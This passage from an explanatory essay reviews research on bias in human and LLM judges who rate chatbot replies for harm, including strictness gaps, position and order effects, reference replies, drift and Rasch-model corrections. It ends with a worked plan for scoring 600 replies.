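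Scoring each item in isolation doesn't change how strict a judge is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. The strictest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's, although their scores correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Repeating the calls made a model's scores more stable but didn't correct its strictness.

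A prompt with one reply can also contain several questions about it, and these can influence each other. When Sunkavalli had six models score each criterion in a separate call, the correlation between criteria beyond what essay quality explained fell from 0.31 to 0.16 for the median model. *Rating the Raters* reversed the order of ten questions about hateful comments. Four of nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers, and for GPT-OSS 120B the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by almost half. Asking each question separately left the models' overall strictness largely unchanged. Separate calls therefore seem most useful when a team needs to tell the criteria apart, but they require one call per criterion.

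### What is hard to judge alone

The main objection to isolation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the first ($24) than for the second ($20), but people who saw both preferred the second. A torn cover is obviously a flaw, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

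Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) call the two situations separate and joint evaluation. Their "evaluability hypothesis" is that many such reversals happen because a feature that is hard to judge alone gets too little weight until there is something to compare it with. The same could happen with harmful chatbot replies. A rater can see at once that a reply is rude, but may not know whether instructions for making a poison are vague or unusually complete.

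In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman tested joint evaluation in hiring. The figures here are from an earlier working paper. The researchers had 554 students play employers. Some saw one employee, who had scored 9 or 10 in the first round of a maths or word task. Others saw a man and a woman, one with each score. Employers knew each employee's gender and that the average score was 10. They could hire an employee they had seen or take a random one from the pool, and they earned $1 for each correct answer their employee gave in the second round.

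In the maths task, 65% of employers who saw only a man who scored 9 hired him, but 44% of those who saw only a woman who scored 10 hired her. Among employers who saw both, 57% hired the woman and 3% hired the man. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers hired the weaker employee in separate evaluation, compared with 8% in joint evaluation. Gender did not predict performance in the second round.

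These figures probably overstate how much comparison improved judgment, because seeing both employees also changed the employer's options. An employer who saw only the 9 could hire a known, slightly weak employee or gamble on a random one, with roughly a dollar at stake. An employer who saw both could hire a known 10. Someone who dislikes gambling might reasonably hire the 9 in the first case but not in the second. Employers who tolerated more risk were indeed less likely to hire an employee on offer. Dislike of risk doesn't explain the preference for the weaker man over the stronger woman, but the evidence on gender is less secure. When Bohnet and colleagues tested both changes together, joint evaluation still significantly increased the weight employers gave to performance, but the drop in the weight they gave to gender was no longer significant.

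Joint evaluation isn't always better. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) asks whether either mode is reliable. A comparison draws attention to whatever differs between the options, even if the difference hardly matters. This may be why, in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, superficial changes to a response flipped many more of the LLM judges' direct comparisons than their standalone scores.

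### Fixed reference items

A team can show raters the same few reference replies, such as two for each point on the scale, alongside every reply they score. This gives raters something to compare against without showing them other items from the batch. If a reference for a "2" gives half the steps for making a poison, the rater can see that a reply with all the steps is worse. The references may influence scores, but they are the same for every reply, so an LLM judge that sees one reply per prompt still scores each reply independently of the others in the batch.

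Anand's results suggest that such details can matter a lot. On the same questions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, Anand compared a generic 0-to-5 scale with the benchmark's own instructions. Those instructions use a 1-to-10 scale and include reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding questions. Differences between chatbots accounted for 4.8% of the variation in scores with the generic scale and 8.4% with the benchmark's instructions. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. But the wording and scale also changed, so the reference answers may account for only part of the gain.

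The employers in Bohnet's experiment also had a reference, the average score of 10, but about half hired a lone employee who scored 9. A concrete example may be a more helpful reference than a number, though dislike of risk could partly explain the result.

A fixed reference can itself bias scores. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, a past decision affected the judgement of a near-copy much more than that of a different case. An LLM judge may therefore score a reply closer to a reference's score when the two are similar. A team can check for this by swapping in a second set of references and counting how many verdicts change. The listening tests showed that part of the range effect also remains when human raters are given references.

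References from both ends of the scale also show raters the range in advance, like the preview that made handball coaches less cautious in their early grades. But someone who has just read a terrible example may find the next reply mild by comparison. A few practice replies between the references and the first real one should reduce this contrast, though they take a few minutes.

Evaluators can also use items with human scores to correct a judge's scores afterwards. Sunkavalli measured each model's average error in strictness on a sample of essays and subtracted it from the model's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten essays in the sample and to 160 with a hundred. With a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest models had wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter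 of its decisions were still wrong. The correction removes a constant error but not the judge's disagreements with human scorers about particular essays.

### Choosing between two outputs

A direct choice between two outputs doesn't depend on a scale, so it avoids drift in how a rater uses one. To compare this method with standalone scoring, Anand calculated how reliable a single judge could become with an unlimited number of test questions. More questions average out luck but not the judge's personal taste in chatbots, so the limit is

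highest reliability = quality variance / (quality variance + taste variance)

where quality variance comes from differences between chatbots that all judges share. For standalone scores, the limit was between 0.60 and 0.79 with nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and between 0.80 and 0.93 with only the six current ones. For choices it was 0.99, or 0.95 to 0.97 without the oldest chatbots. The advantage of choices is therefore modest with good judges, and the figures for choices come from only about a dozen chatbots.

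However, each output is now context for the other, and their order affects which one wins. A chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. The gap varied between chatbots and reached 25 points for one. In 53 published comparisons that Anand collected, the median improvement was 7 points, so failing to control the order could create or hide a typical improvement. Only 16% of the papers in Anand's audit that used an LLM judge to compare systems reported controlling the order.

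People seem to have much less position bias than LLM judges. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) added a term for position to the model that turns choices into ratings. Position was worth about 38 rating points with an LLM judge and about 3 with people. For comparison, 50 points separated the best model on Chatbot Arena from the tenth best.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of comparisons. This cancels the average advantage of a position, but it can't show whether both outputs are harmful. A team could solve that problem by comparing every reply with the same reference reply, one that only just breaks the policy. A reply that the judge finds more harmful than the reference in both orders counts as a violation, and a person checks replies with conflicting results. Anand's comparisons also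 used a single model, GPT-4o mini, as the reference, but they measured quality rather than harm.

### Breaks and second looks

For human raters, a break is the closest equivalent to a fresh session. In the German interviews, contrast with the previous candidate weakened after an hour and nearly disappeared overnight. Breaks should also reduce tiredness, but they can't be relied on to reset a standard that has become stricter.

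Very short sessions also have a drawback, because the previous item tends to affect ratings most near the start of a session, while people are still getting used to the scale. Four sessions of ten replies contain more of these early ratings than one session of forty. Practice replies at the start of each session reduce the problem. An hour with one break in the middle is a reasonable compromise, though the studies above did not test it.

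A team can also treat scores as provisional and let raters revise them at the end, when they know the whole range. This is meant to correct for raters' caution at the start. Wang and Pananjady point out that revising requires raters to remember earlier items accurately, and that a judge with a favourite could lower the scores of its rivals. Memory is less of a problem with chatbot replies, because raters can reopen them. But the German evaluators finalised their ratings at the end of the session and still showed contrast effects, and end-of-contest scoring by Eurovision juries didn't remove the advantage of later songs. Revision also makes scores depend more on the range of the batch, which is a mistake if "harmful" should mean the same in every batch. A team that allows revision should keep both the original and revised scores to see what changed.

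### Repeated items

Repeated items can reveal drift, though they don't reduce it. If a rater scores the same reply twice and the scores differ, the difference can't come from a change in quality. Human raters may remember their first score, so the repeats should be days apart and hidden among new replies.

An LLM judge's strictness can change when the provider replaces the model, though it doesn't drift from tiredness. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness changed in all five, by up to 133 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both models would have detected four of the changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have required about 100 essays. More essays help because the uncertainty in the average change equals the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by the square root of the number of essays. With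 a standard deviation of 50 points, the uncertainty is 11 points for 20 essays and 5 for 100.

### Correcting for what the rater had seen

Wang and Pananjady tried to correct for context with a model of how people learn a scale. They had people judge the size of circles, a task with right answers. In the first experiment, 240 online workers each saw five circles, one at a time, and placed each circle in one of ten bins, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%. Workers earned a bonus for accuracy and could not go back. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders of the five circles.

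The same circle got different average scores depending on when workers saw it. The two smallest circles scored lower when they came later, and the largest scored somewhat higher, because workers avoided extremes until they had seen more of the set. Even among circles shown first, larger ones scored higher, so the workers had some idea of what to expect, perhaps from the examples in the instructions or the size of their screen.

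A second experiment showed that workers scored circles relative to the others they had seen. Fifty workers each saw ten circles, and the last five were the same large ones for everyone. For half of the workers, the first five were small, and the large circles then got an average score of 8.99 out of 10. For the other half, the first five were also large, and the same final five averaged 6.78.

In the model, a rater places each item among those seen so far and turns its rank into a score between 0 and 1:

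score = rank among items so far / (number of items so far + 1) + noise

The lowest item has rank 1. The first item always gets a score of 1/2, apart from noise, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets 1/3 or 2/3. Wang and Pananjady prove that if all orders are equally likely, these scores estimate an item's final place with the smallest possible expected squared error. But they can still put items in the wrong order.

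Suppose that five replies arrive in the order A, B, C, D, E, and that A is the least harmful, followed by E, B, C and D. The correction multiplies each score by the number of items so far plus one, rounds the result to a possible rank, and inserts the item at that place in the list:

| Reply | Score | Calculation | List so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 × 2 = 1 | A |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 × 3 = 2 | A, B |
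| C | 0.75 | 0.75 × 4 = 3 | A, B, C |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 × 5 = 4 | A, B, C, D |
| E | 0.33 | 0.33 × 6 = 2 | A, E, B, C, D |

The raw scores make E look less harmful than A, because E followed three worse replies while A had nothing before it. The correction puts them in the right order. Wang and Pananjady tested this sequence with circles. Of the 25 workers who correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, 16 had given scores that implied the opposite.

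Rounding corrects small errors in the scores but not large ones. If E had scored 0.45 instead of 0.33, the calculation would have given 2.7, and E would have been placed after B. Rounding corrects errors of less than half a rank, which is a score difference of 0.08 for the fifth item but only 0.01 for the fiftieth. Misplacements are therefore common late in a long session, though each moves an item only a small fraction of the list's length.

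Raters also bring experience to the task. The model represents this experience as a number of imaginary items that the rater saw before the session, and adds them to the count. With ten imaginary items, the first real item can score anything from 1/12 to 11/12, and the algorithm corrects the scores much less.

The correction had mixed results with real workers. It gave a better ranking than the raw scores in two experiments that used orders designed to mislead. One used the order from the table. The other used ten circles, and there the correction helped only with a suitable number of imaginary items, such as five or ten. In the experiment with all 120 orders, the raw scores gave a better ranking, and the algorithm overcorrected, especially when it was set to assume little experience. That experiment is the most relevant to a team that shuffles its items, which would also have to estimate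 the number of imaginary items without knowing the true ranking.

The model also assumes that raters place each item correctly among all the earlier ones, apart from noise, and it leaves out other influences, such as the previous score. Its result is a ranking, which can't show how many replies break a policy. Wang and Pananjady seem right to suggest using the corrected ranking as extra information, for example to flag a candidate whose place differs from the one the raw scores imply.

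### Models with terms for rater and position

When several people score overlapping sets of replies, a many-facet Rasch model can separate strict raters from mild replies. Terms for position and the previous reply can go into the same equation. For a yes-or-no verdict, it becomes

log-odds of "harmful" = harm − strictness + d × position + b × previous reply's harm

Here a stricter rater needs more evidence before calling a reply "harmful". A rater with a strictness of 0 calls a reply with a harm of 1 "harmful" 73% of the time, and a rater with a strictness of 1 does so 50% of the time. If d is −0.01, the first rater's rate falls to 62% by the fiftieth reply. The same terms can be used in the version for scores with several levels.

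The model can do this only if the raters' sets overlap and their orders differ. If two raters share no replies, even indirectly through others, the model can't distinguish a stricter rater from one who had milder replies.

Three studies that applied Rasch models to LLM judges in 2026 show how useful the strictness term is. In Sunkavalli's tests on English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. *Rating the Raters* found that all nine models were more likely to flag hateful comments than the median person. None of the three studies includes a term for an item's position in a session, but two of their methods can help detect drift.

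One way to check for drift in raters' strictness is to estimate it separately for each condition, as *Rating the Raters* did for the two question orders. A team could estimate one strictness for the first half of each rater's sessions and another for the second half. The other method uses residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. If a model without a position term fits well, the average residual should be close to zero at every position. A steady rise or fall across positions would indicate drift.

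*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* used residuals to test whether people and 17 LLM judges find the same summaries hard to score, and found that they mostly don't. The sizes of the human and LLM residuals had a correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.37 for the quality estimates. Disagreement among LLM judges is therefore a poor guide to which replies need more human ratings.

A single strictness value can also be too simple. On two of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, the models were harsher towards good essays than towards weak ones. The range effect can distort people's scores in a similar way. An extra term in the equation can describe such a pattern, but only if there are enough ratings at each level.

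### A plan for 600 chatbot replies

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot gives fewer harmful replies than the old one. It has 300 prompts, 600 replies, twelve human raters and one LLM judge. Scores run from 0 (harmless) to 3 (severe), and an average of at least 1.5 counts as a violation.

First, experts choose eight reference replies, two for each score, and write a sentence explaining each one. They also agree on scores for 30 check replies. None of these replies come from the 600. The people and the LLM judge see the same references.

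Three people score each reply, so each person scores 150, half from each version. The two replies to one prompt go to different people, because similar items tend to influence each other most. Any two people share about 27 replies on average, which is enough to compare their strictness. Each person works through five sessions on separate days:

| Session | New replies | Check replies | Repeats | Total |
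|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, each | 32 | 6 | 0 | 38 |
| 5 | 22 | 6 | 10 | 38 |
| All five | 150 | 30 | 10 | 190 |

At 90 seconds per reply, a session takes 57 minutes, with a ten-minute break in the middle. It starts with the references and three practice replies that don't count. Each rater gets a separate random order that mixes the two versions equally in every session. Three of the six check replies come before the break and three after, and each one comes early for half of the raters and late for the others. The repeats come from the rater's first session. Raters don't see other people's scores or the judge's, and they get no feedback on the check replies because feedback can change their standard. The checks and repeats make up about a fifth of the 2,280 ratings.

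The LLM judge gets one reply per call, with the instructions and references first so that the provider can cache them. It scores each reply three times, with the descriptions of the scores in a different order each time. Xu and colleagues found that, for most models, a few random orders are enough to reduce the error from position bias. The team turns off response caching and has the judge score the 30 check replies at the start and end of the project, to see whether the model has changed. In total, the scoring takes 1,980 calls. To correct for the judge's strictness, the team estimates it from the human scores for 100 random replies, then tests the correction on the other 500.

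The team checks for drift within sessions by comparing the 180 early scores for check replies with the 180 late ones, counting missed violations and false alarms separately. If scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points after adjusting for the reply and the rater, this comparison would detect a shift of 0.18 points about 80% of the time. The team uses the 120 repeats to check for changes between the first day and the last. Because raters may drift by different amounts, the team should calculate margins of error using the twelve raters, not the individual ratings, as the independent units.

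To test for serial correlation, the team fits this regression to the human scores:

score = rater's leniency + a × harm + b × previous reply's harm + d × position + noise

The measure of a reply's harm is the average of the other two raters' scores, or the experts' score for a check reply. Leaving out the rater's own scores keeps a generous mood from being mistaken for assimilation. There are 2,160 pairs of neighbouring replies, excluding pairs separated by a break. If harm has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error of b is about 0.02. The estimate of b will be about a fifth too small because the average of two people's scores is an imperfect measure of harm.

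The team then shuffles the order of the replies within each half-session a thousand times, keeping each score with its reply, and recalculates b each time. If the real b is outside the middle 95% of these values, the previous reply probably affected the score. A second regression adds the rater's previous score, to check for contrast with the previous reply and assimilation to the previous score at the same time.

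Even a clear effect may change few verdicts. If b is −0.1, a person scores a reply 0.2 points lower after reading one that is 2 points worse than average. If the other two people read it after ordinary replies, its average falls by less than 0.07 points. The team can send replies with averages near 1.5 to a fourth person if one of the three had just read an extreme reply. Drift should affect both versions about equally because every session includes both, but it can still distort the overall rate of violations.

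The report should give:

- the violation rate for each version and the difference between them, with margins of error, from the raw scores and from the model with rater and position terms;
- the estimates of b and d with their intervals, including those close to zero;
- the missed violations and false alarms before and after the break, and the share of repeats that got a different verdict;
- the range of strictness among the twelve people, and the judge's strictness before correction;
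- the judge's exact model version, instructions, references and orders of score descriptions.

The team should also publish each rating with its rater, session, position and time. Chatbot preference datasets usually omit this information, which others need to repeat the test for serial correlation.
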